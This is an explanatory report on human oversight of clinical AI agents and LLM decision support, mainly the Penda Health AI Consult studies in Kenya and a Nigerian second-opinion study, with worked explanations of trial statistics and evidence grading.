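# Human oversight of AI agents in clinical diagnosis: what the pilots show and why results differ between institutions

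## What AI agents do in diagnosis and monitoring, and what oversight means

Clinics and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to take patients' histories, read scans, suggest diagnoses, check what clinicians write and monitor inpatients for signs of decline. In most of these uses, a doctor, nurse or other clinician is responsible for catching the software's mistakes, which is called human oversight. Whether oversight works depends on what the software does, what the clinician can see of its work, and how much time remains to act once an error is found.

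### Agents, decision support and risk scores

The simplest of these tools is a risk score. A model takes in a fixed set of measurements, such as age, pulse and blood results, and returns a number, for example a 12% chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Decision support is a wider category that includes any software that advises a clinician, who then decides and acts. The advice may be a risk score, a warning that two drugs interact, or a paragraph of comments on a draft diagnosis. Many newer tools write such comments with a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to read and write language.

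An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing questions, tests or tool calls based on earlier results. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as a search of the patient's record. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to optimize a patient's blood-thinning treatment. A risk score would return only the chance of bleeding, whereas an agent can retrieve the guideline, assess the bleeding risk, check for interacting drugs and then recommend a monitoring schedule.

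Whether a system is an agent and how autonomous it is are separate questions. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, distinguishes agents from an autonomous system that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care. That system makes its diagnosis alone but follows one fixed path, whereas an agent that plans ten steps may need a clinician to sign off on each one. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) found no shared meaning of "agentic" in interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States. It also found that systems companies promote as autonomous were working under near-total human oversight in practice.

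Most evidence from live care concerns decision support and risk scores, not agents. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* identified 6,188 studies of decision support models published between 1998 and 2024, of which 510 included validation in real clinical settings. The literature on agents is newer and smaller. In *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026) found 43 studies that met their definition. Most took place in simulated or laboratory settings, and they rarely addressed clinical outcomes or safety. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an earlier review that found no multi-center prospective trials among 20 peer-reviewed agent studies, and another review of seven studies in which only one system had been used with real patients.

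Findings on oversight in live care therefore apply to agents by extension. Some seem fairly safe to extend. A clinician who is too busy to read a warning from decision-support software will probably be too busy to read one from an agent. Extending the findings is less safe when an agent takes many steps. A doctor can judge one risk score in seconds but may be unable to retrace a dozen tool calls, and *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) warns that an early error can spread through later steps before anyone intervenes.

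### One patient, from clinic to ward

When a 67-year-old man comes to a clinic with a cough, a fever and shortness of breath, an agent may take his history by chat before he sees anyone, choosing each question based on his last answer. AMIE, a diagnostic agent from Google, works this way. A clinician can follow the chat and interrupt. Alternatively, the clinician can read the transcript afterwards and ask about anything the agent left out, but only if they notice the omission.

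Next, an agent can propose a chest X-ray and a blood count or, where the clinic permits it, order them itself. Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommending and executing critical. They write that in current applications, agents mostly gather information and do preparatory work while clinicians keep the final decisions. For this patient, the natural point for a clinician to intervene is just before the order is sent.

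When the results are back, the agent can offer a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, such as pneumonia followed by heart failure. The clinician can reorder the list or add to it. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its failure to flag something, without enough checking. If the list omits a blood clot in the lung, a doctor who would have considered one without the agent may overlook it.

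Software can also write the record of the visit. Hyperscribe, an agent from the company Canvas Medical, turns the audio of a consultation into structured updates to the patient's chart. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, report that Hyperscribe once entered the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The clinician spotted the mistake. With a note checker, such as AI Consult in clinics in Nairobi, the clinician writes the note and the software comments on it.

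Suppose the man's pneumonia is bad enough for him to be admitted to hospital. On the ward, a model may recalculate his risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whenever a nurse enters new vital signs, and send an alert if the risk passes a threshold. The nurse or doctor who receives the alert can examine him, start treatment or dismiss it. If the model misses his decline, there is no alert to review, and staff must notice the decline on their ordinary rounds. After he goes home, an AI system may phone him to ask about his breathing, with no clinician on the line, and transfer the call to a nurse if his answers meet a preset criterion.

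### Who acts first

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) sorts these arrangements by whether a human or the AI acts first.

In silent deployment, the AI runs on live data, and staff record its outputs without showing them to those giving care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an example from Britain's National Health Service. The AI system read X-rays in "shadow mode", hidden from radiologists, so it could not bias their reading or delay care. Silent deployment measures the AI's accuracy without influencing clinicians, but it cannot show whether they would have acted on the output, or acted well.

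Human-in-the-loop means that a clinician reviews each AI output before it affects care. For instance, an AI system might draft a reply to a patient's message, which a clinician edits and then sends or discards. Human-on-the-loop means that the AI acts first, and a clinician watches, audits or receives escalated cases. In follow-up telephone calls, for example, the system talks to the patient, and staff review selected conversations later. Poursoltan and colleagues add an automated category, in which the AI does the routine work under established escalation rules and staff deal with the cases it passes on. They do not regard more automation as the natural endpoint, and expect that a human in the loop may remain the right choice for many applications.

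Going live also changes what the accuracy figures mean. A silent model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom deteriorate. If the hospital then shows the flags to nurses, and their early treatment spares 20 of the 40, only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate. The model's measured precision falls from 40% to 20%, although patients are better off. For this reason, Poursoltan and colleagues want hospitals to evaluate a live system by comparing care with and without it, preferably with random assignment.

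### Stopping, approving and auditing

People use "oversight" for at least three jobs, and a hospital that does one of them well may be doing the others badly.

One job of oversight is to stop harm as it happens. This requires someone who is present or quickly reachable, can see the problem and has the authority to halt the system. Agents make the job harder because they take actions themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that a transcription error used to produce a flawed note, but in an agentic workflow it could trigger a medication order before any clinician steps in. For a human on the loop, finding an error in time to correct it therefore matters more than finding it eventually.

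Clinicians approve an output before anything reaches the patient, so they have more time, but approval can become automatic. Someone who has signed 60 sound drafts in an afternoon may sign the next one without reading it. The approval rate will not show this because, as Poursoltan and colleagues observe, light editing can mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them carefully. The human is not always right, either. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error explained nearly half of the disagreements. Hospitals can save clinicians' attention by requiring approval for fewer actions. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes that hospitals sort an agent's actions by clinical risk. The agent could watch laboratory trends or identify missing tests by itself,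 while riskier steps would need a clinician's confirmation or mandatory escalation. Requiring fewer approvals does not reduce the legal duties of oversight, under which a physician can be answerable both for following bad advice and for ignoring good advice.

Auditing happens afterwards, usually too late to help the patient concerned, though it may protect the next one. It depends on a usable record. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) presents Decision2Care, an agent that logs the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option. A clinician can use the log to approve, change or reject a proposed order. Reviewers can later use it to retrace a missed diagnosis, as doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference, where staff review cases that ended badly. The evaluation used only past cases, so how clinicians would use the log during a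 working day is still unknown.

The Hyperscribe team audited its software in live use, analyzing 107 pieces of clinician feedback over three months. After the mix-up over the patient's father, engineers rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and changed the speech recognition supplier. Error reports fell from 79% of feedback to 30%, though these are shares of the comments clinicians chose to send, not error rates in the notes. In the team's controlled experiments, four successive versions of the software scored a median of 83% to 84% against clinicians' criteria, and the score rose to about 95% when the engineers switched to newer underlying models. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the developer, acknowledge that better models probably helped more than their changes to prompts.

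### How studies measure an effect

Studies of these systems report two kinds of outcome. A process outcome measures what clinicians did or wrote. A patient outcome measures what happened to patients, such as unresolved illness, admission to hospital or death. One can improve without the other. Suppose reviewers find a diagnostic error in 40 of 200 notes written without AI and in 30 of 200 written with it. The process outcome is better with AI, with an error rate of 15% instead of 20%. If four patients in each group are admitted to hospital, the patient outcome is the same, perhaps because most of the errors were harmless or because the study was too small to detect a difference.

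In blinded expert review, experts judge whether each case contains an error without knowing whether AI was involved, which guards against favoritism. Suppose the AI group and the comparison group each contain 30 true errors, but an unblinded reviewer who likes the technology excuses five in the AI group. The count becomes 25 against 30, which falsely suggests that AI reduced errors. Removing the label may not be enough, because style can reveal the source. When Shah and colleagues asked clinicians to guess whether consultation transcripts were real or computer-generated, the clinicians recognized 95 of the 110 synthetic ones.

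A randomized trial assigns patients to arms by chance, so the arms differ only in treatment and chance variation. In a trial of advice software, a clinician who sees the AI's comments on one patient may apply what they learned to a later patient in the comparison group. A cluster-randomized trial avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as all of one clinician's patients, to the same arm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial that randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with an LLM and 51 to work without one. Together they saw 9,691 patients.

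Patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information when a trial randomizes clusters than when it randomizes individuals. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ measures how alike patients in a cluster are, from 0 to 1. The Kenyan trial had about 94 patients per officer. If ρ were just 0.01, the design effect would be about 1.93, and the 9,691 patients would provide roughly as much information as 5,000 randomized individually.

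Trials often express the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of patients who had it divided by the number who did not. If 10 of 100 patients remain ill with AI and 20 of 100 without it, the odds are 10/90, or 0.11, and 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.44. A value below 1 favors the AI here, and 1 means no difference. (The risk itself has halved, from 20% to 10%. Odds ratios look more dramatic than risks when events are common.)

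The 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. In the example with 100 patients per group, the interval runs from about 0.20 to 1.01, so it just includes 1, the value that means no effect. With 1,000 patients per group and the same percentages, it narrows to between 0.34 and 0.58.

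The Kenyan trial found an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure within 14 days, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so its data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The adjustment for other factors matters because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the LLM (2.2%) than without it (2.0%).

### The evidence map of July 2026

In a map published in July 2026, Xu and colleagues graded the evidence behind individual clinical agents. They searched journals, preprints, news, and government and industry websites up to October 15, 2025, and placed each agent in one of four tiers.

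| Tier | Evidence required | Agents listed |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No peer-reviewed evaluation | 20 |
| E1 | Early observation or simulation, with a stated task, setting, comparator and process measure, but no effect on patients shown | 9 |
| E2 | Prospective, non-randomized study in a clinical workflow, with a comparator and process or intermediate outcomes | 0 |
| E3 | Randomized or quasi-experimental study of outcomes that matter to patients | 0 |

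None of the 29 agents had reached E2. Only ten have a diagnostic use; the others include billing assistants, a pharmacy robot and drug discovery systems. AMIE is at E1, based on simulated consultations. The Kenyan trial has the kind of design E3 requires, but it tested decision support rather than an agent, so it does not count as E3 evidence for one.

Tiers in one review do not correspond directly to tiers in another. Fan and colleagues use a five-level scale whose top level, "prospective workflow", includes silent deployment, so an agent could reach it without any clinician having seen its output. Xu and colleagues similarly caution that their grades measure "developmental readiness, not deployment readiness".

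A company's account of its own pilot belongs at E0 because no independent reviewer has examined it. The account may be true, but the company chooses which site and months to publicize, and it seldom reports what happened at a comparable clinic without the product. If a press release announces that missed diagnoses fell by 30%, a reader cannot tell whether the drop came from the agent, extra doctors or a change in how the clinic counted. Even an accurate figure may measure the wrong thing. Cohere Health, which automates insurers' advance approval of treatments, reports that it approves 90% of requests automatically, but this figure does not show how many of the decisions were right. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also found in interviews that commercial promises went beyond what the systems did in practice.

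Xu and colleagues apply this rule unevenly. Twelve of their 20 E0 entries rest on vendor or press material, five on announcements of integrations and three on preprints. Yet they rate products from Oracle, Salesforce and Microsoft E1, although the stated basis is vendor claims or press reports. Under a strict reading of the definitions, those three would also be E0, leaving 23 agents with no peer-reviewed evaluation and six at E1.

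## An AI that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, which see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with a three-year diploma and an internship but no medical degree, who often has no senior colleague to ask. In February 2024 Penda gave its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses an LLM to comment on the note an officer is writing. Three studies have since examined the tool, all within this one network. The first looked at whether the advice was safe, the second at whether officers made fewer errors with it, and the third at whether patients recovered better.

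### From a button to a background check

In the first version, an officer clicked a button during the visit, chose one of four kinds of feedback, and read what OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about the case. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers tended to open the tool for unclear cases and skip it when a case looked familiar. This makes it weaker as a safety net, because a clinician can be confident and wrong. Obong'o and colleagues recommended finding alternatives to a tool that runs only on request.

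The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, checks notes without the officer having to click (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Whenever an officer finishes typing in a key field (the complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on, the software sends the note so far to GPT-4o, which responds in under three seconds on average. A green check mark means no concern. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the note, which triggers a new check, or leave the decision as it is.

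In WEMU's public radio story *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was high, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

In this human-in-the-loop arrangement, the software and the officer oversee each other, because the software checks the officer's notes and the officer then has to judge its feedback.

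Much of Penda's design work went into timing and thresholds. Its team first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and felt awkward about taking it back. Early versions also showed red for gaps in the patient's history. It was reasonable to request the missing details, but recording them all would have required far more documentation than the clinics were used to, so Penda loosened that threshold and kept red for missing vital signs.

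The model can only check what the officer types. If the officer doesn't ask about a symptom, or doesn't record the answer, a green check mark gives no information about that symptom.

### Harmful advice and ignored advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the earliest of the three studies, covers the button version. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. All of these visits used the "comprehensive" prompt, which gave the longest answers but accounted for only 15% of officers' interactions with the tool over its first eight months, according to Obong'o and colleagues.

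Reviewers found a safety concern, most often an inappropriate medicine, in 547 (37%) of the notes the officers wrote before the AI commented. The AI's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits and contained invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. In one case, an officer wrote "FGC" for "fair general condition", and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision".

Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), with major concerns in 37 and minor ones in 78. In 67 of the 115, the final note included all or part of the harmful recommendation. Officers changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of all visits. In 362 visits, they kept a risky plan even though the AI had given helpful guidance.

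From these counts, Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that officers preferred bad advice to good, which would be a serious problem for any system that relies on them to filter it. The 22% appears to be the 118 visits in which the AI's advice reduced a risk, divided by the roughly 540 visits whose first note contained a risk. A visit counted toward the 118 only if the officer changed the note. The 58% required only that harmful content be in the final note. When the team audited the cases with major concerns, most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. In such cases, the wrong treatment stays in the final note if the officer changes nothing.

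Part of the gap may therefore be inertia, although the paper does not test this. Inertia is still a failure of oversight. An officer has less reason to recheck a mistake that the AI has approved.

The individual judgments are also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a second physician checked only a tenth of the visits. Penda's follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice. Every visit in the review used the AI, so the review cannot show whether the AI made care better or worse.

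### Fewer errors, after coaching

When Penda rolled out the second version, it switched the tool on for a random half of its officers at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Some officers left before the start, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. For officers without it, the software ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

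OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the 108 physicians who rated the notes. These raters, 29 of them from Kenya, scored a random sample of 5,666 visits. They knew nothing about AI Consult or which group a visit belonged to. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

After a one-month settling-in period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The paper's estimates of errors averted imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 50%, compared with 57%.

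When two physicians rated the same note, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the raters were blinded, this noise should make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one. A bigger worry is that they judged care from what officers wrote. The tool prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who asked the same questions but recorded more of the answers would have looked like a better clinician. The largest reduction, 32%, was in errors of history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. But the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the AI group, which is harder to attribute to longer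 notes.

The result was nearly much weaker, because at the start officers who could see the alerts left about as many problems in place as officers who could not. Penda tracked visits "left in red", in which the last check on some part of the note was still red. These initially made up 35% to 40% of visits in both groups.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found them generally sound, and set about changing how officers responded:

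- Well-regarded colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others one to one.
- Each officer received their own left-in-red rate and learned how it ranked against their peers'. Many were surprised.
- Managers publicly recognized officers and clinics that used the tool well.
- Coaches asked officers to write notes during the visit. Some had been writing them up after the patient had already collected medicine, when an alert could no longer help.

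The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% in the period that followed, and the reduction in diagnostic errors rose from 6% to 16%. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, and engineers had also fixed a slowdown that was delaying the alerts. Coaching also did not have a lasting effect on everyone, as the officers who left the most alerts in red slipped back toward the end.

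An officer might game a target like this by typing whatever clears a red alert. The physicians' ratings are some evidence that the colors tracked real quality. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and in 21% of those where it was left in green. But one in three green treatment plans also contained an error, and an officer who reads a green check mark as clearance will miss the errors in both diagnosis and treatment.

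Penda's safety reports included two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer without the tool, while a silent version logged several red alerts that the officer could not see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw an officer with the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen and a reassessment of the child's breathing, but red alerts did not reliably appear on screen that early in the rollout, and Penda could not establish whether the officer saw them. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable if the officers had seen the alerts and acted on them.

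Follow-up calls showed no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' behavior was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the treatment they wanted.

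### Recovery in the randomized trial

The trial introduced earlier, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' recovery as its main measure. It ran at all 16 clinics from April 22 to July 16, 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits but had no part in the trial. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

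Before the trial began, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) set out the aim of testing whether fewer patients would need to return with unresolved problems or seek emergency care. The trial defined either outcome as treatment failure and also counted safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from a panel of six Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing which arm the patient was in.

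The failure rate was 2.2% with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). The paper reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) and estimates five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The notes did improve. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The rollout study found the same pattern, and the result is more believable because this trial used a local panel and had a different funder. Recovery did not improve. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston offers the explanation that many primary care conditions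 clear up by themselves.

The trial found little difference between the two arms on specific conditions. Officers in both were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure and refer malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the tool, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

Fourteen patients in the AI arm and 17 in the other went to hospital or died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could not have detected a rare harm. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but according to its discussion, the similar numbers in the two arms do not prove equal safety.

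Two features of the trial probably narrowed the gap between the arms. Officers received no extra encouragement to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached them intensively during the rollout. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, in the same network and with a similar number of officers, so many officers in the comparison arm had probably used AI Consult shortly before. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the first check came back red had fallen from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If those lessons lasted, the comparison arm was already benefiting from the AI.

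### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

Slightly more patients in the AI arm had a treatment failure, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 favors the AI. WEMU describes the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which a reader could easily mistake for fewer patients in the AI arm having one.

The likeliest explanation is that the two arms drew their patients from different clinics. Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the comparison arm. At Pipeline the figures were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied most of the AI patients, the AI arm will look worse even if the tool helps everywhere. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

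| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI in each clinic, but higher with AI overall because most of the AI patients attended the clinic with sicker people. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The trial adjusts for this by allowing each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate.

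The claim that this happened in Nairobi is an inference, because the paper reports how many patients each clinic contributed but not how many treatments failed there. Differences between officers could also have played a part, for instance if a few busy officers in the AI arm had unusually high failure rates. The paper does report that the estimated effect favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the model behind those estimates pulls each clinic's result toward the average for all of them.

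The adjusted ratio is still the better guide, because the raw comparison mixes the effect of the tool with the effect of the clinic. Splitting the officers within each clinic, as Penda did for the rollout, would probably have brought the two figures closer.

### What officers did with red alerts

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly safe and appropriate in 42.4%, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. It was neutral on the rest.

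Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel then judged that the decision to follow the advice or depart from it was not clinically justified in 71.6% of cases.

The panel faulted 716 of the 1,000 decisions, and officers rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases. They followed it in full in another 195. Even if the panel faulted all the decisions in both groups, at least 289 of the faulted decisions came from officers who followed part of the advice. The true number is probably higher, because following mostly sound advice in full would seldom be a mistake. The typical fault seems to have been accepting only some of the advice, such as ordering the missing test but keeping the unnecessary antibiotic.

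Officers left much good advice unused, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. A pop-up that officers must acknowledge can ensure that they see an alert. Judging by the rollout, getting them to act on it also takes managers who follow up.

The panel's verdict has limits. The physicians worked from the record, while the officer had the patient in the room and may have known that a drug was out of stock or a test too expensive. Advice can also be safe but not worth following. Njeri told WEMU that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot measure how often the model missed a dangerous error.

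### How many patients would a trial need?

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, told WEMU that treatment failures are too rare in primary care for a trial of this size to detect a meaningful difference. He said that would take about 139,000 people. The published paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, but for rare clinical events such as hospitalization and death. The University of Birmingham also links the number to hospitalization and death. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the outside analysis of sample size concerned adding serious adverse events as a main outcome.

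The rate of treatment failure was also as expected. The planners had predicted that treatment would fail for 2% of patients without the AI, and it failed for 2.0%, yet the paper's discussion attributes the trial's result to an event rate that was "lower than anticipated". The planners had also assumed that the tool would halve the failure rate, but nothing in the results suggests an effect that large.

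A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates without and with the AI. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level. Doubling n gives the total sample size for an individually randomized trial, and multiplying that total by the design effect adjusts for clustering by officer. The planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, and the width of the trial's confidence interval implies about 1.4, so the assumption was sound.

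| Effect to detect | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Total, individually randomized | Total with design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halved, as planned | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, odds ratio 0.77 | 2.0% | 1.55% | 26,700 | 40,000 |
| Treatment failure cut by an eighth | 2.0% | 1.75% | 92,400 | 138,600 |
| Hospitalization or death, odds ratio 0.77 | 0.37% | 0.28% | 144,000 | 216,000 |

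To confirm an effect as large as the one the trial estimated, researchers would need about 40,000 patients, less than a third of Mateen's figure. His number fits a smaller effect, a cut of one eighth in treatment failures. It is also the right order of magnitude for hospitalization and death. The claim is therefore reasonable for those targets, but it overstates what it would take to follow up the trial's own main result. (The true effect could of course be smaller than the estimate, or zero, in which case 40,000 patients would not settle the matter.)

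At the trial's pace, Penda could enroll 40,000 patients in about a year, but finding enough officers would be harder. A clustered trial can never provide more information than k/ρ individually randomized patients, where k is the number of officers and ρ is the similarity term from the design effect. If the design effect is 1.5 with 90 patients per officer, ρ is about 0.0056. Then 103 officers could never provide more information than about 18,300 individually randomized patients, however many people they saw, which is fewer than the 26,700 needed according to the table. With 90 patients per officer, a trial of 40,000 patients would need about 440 officers, more than four times as many as took part, and a trial of 139,000 would need more than 1,500.

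A trial on that scale would have to recruit well beyond Penda. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing care with and without AI for the same patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at two clinics in Nigeria. However, this method assesses care plans rather than recovery.

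## A second opinion from an AI in two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck and colleagues ran their study from January 30 to May 26, 2025, at two private clinics belonging to one company, EHA Clinics, in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. For each patient, one health worker planned care twice, before and after reading an LLM's comments, and a physician then examined the patient. Because the same worker made both plans, the mix of clinics that made the Nairobi trial's results harder to interpret could not affect this study.

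The 21 health workers were community health extension workers, who train for three years, mainly in outreach, prevention and basic care. In understaffed public clinics, they may be the main provider a patient sees. The trial's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the LLM as o1-mini, a small model from September 2024.

### One patient, two plans

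Patients who agreed to take part first saw a health worker, who asked about their symptoms, examined them and wrote a note with a diagnosis and a plan. No test results were available yet, so the plan could be conditional, for example a malaria drug to be given only if a malaria test came back positive. The health workers did not tell patients the diagnosis, and nobody acted on the plans.

The clinic's record system then sent the note to the LLM, which was prompted to give the kind of feedback a supervising physician would give, ideally in two or three short sentences the worker could act on. The prompt included a list of the tests available at the clinic, advice against ordering unnecessary ones and a warning that patients rarely came back for a second visit. In one sample case, the worker planned to give naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure, to a woman with a joint problem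 in her leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM's feedback was to measure the pressure again and, if it stayed high, treat it before starting the painkiller.

The worker then wrote a second version of the note. The research team had trained workers to keep in mind that the feedback might be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with.

Next, the patient saw a physician and repeated the whole story. The physician made an independent plan, ordered tests, treated the patient and sent them home, so the AI's advice never influenced anyone's care. This makes the study similar to a silent deployment, except that a health worker read and responded to the output.

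Before patients left, research staff checked them for symptoms of malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, and offered any of the three tests that the physician had not ordered. Only girls and women aged seven or over were eligible for the urine test, and only adults for the anemia test. The laboratory ran these extra tests over the next day or two, so the results could not affect the physician's original plan.

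Finally, usually that evening or the next day, the physician read all the results and rated the health worker's two plans, labeled A and B, without knowing which was which. The physician judged whether each plan was right for the patient, what harm it would do if it replaced the physician's own plan, and how much healthy life the patient would lose to that harm, on a scale of up to 23 years for an adult and 28 for a child.

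For almost the first four weeks, an error in the record system always labeled the unassisted plan A, so physicians read it first. In the later, randomized visits, physicians were 7 percentage points less likely to pick a plan as less harmful if they had read it first, so the error would have made the AI look better than it was. The team corrected the error by February 25 and discarded the earlier ratings, which left 491 of the 660 visits. The main results on physicians' ratings cover 450 of these. Comparisons that do not rely on ratings use all 660.

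### Four yardsticks

After feedback from the LLM, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care after 95% of visits, and reported an error in only 0.5%. But when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the LLM sometimes made errors. They may have reported few errors after visits because each report required a written explanation.

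The study used four methods to assess whether the revised plans were better. Academic physicians read some patients' notes, and the physicians who had seen the patients rated the plans. The researchers also measured how closely the workers' plans matched the physicians' own, and compared the plans with laboratory results. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

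| Yardstick | Measure | First plan | Change after AI feedback, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers, 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | Plan contains an error | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | Plan contains an error | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Agreement with physician's plan, 660 patients | Lacks a drug the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (−3.0 to 0.2) |
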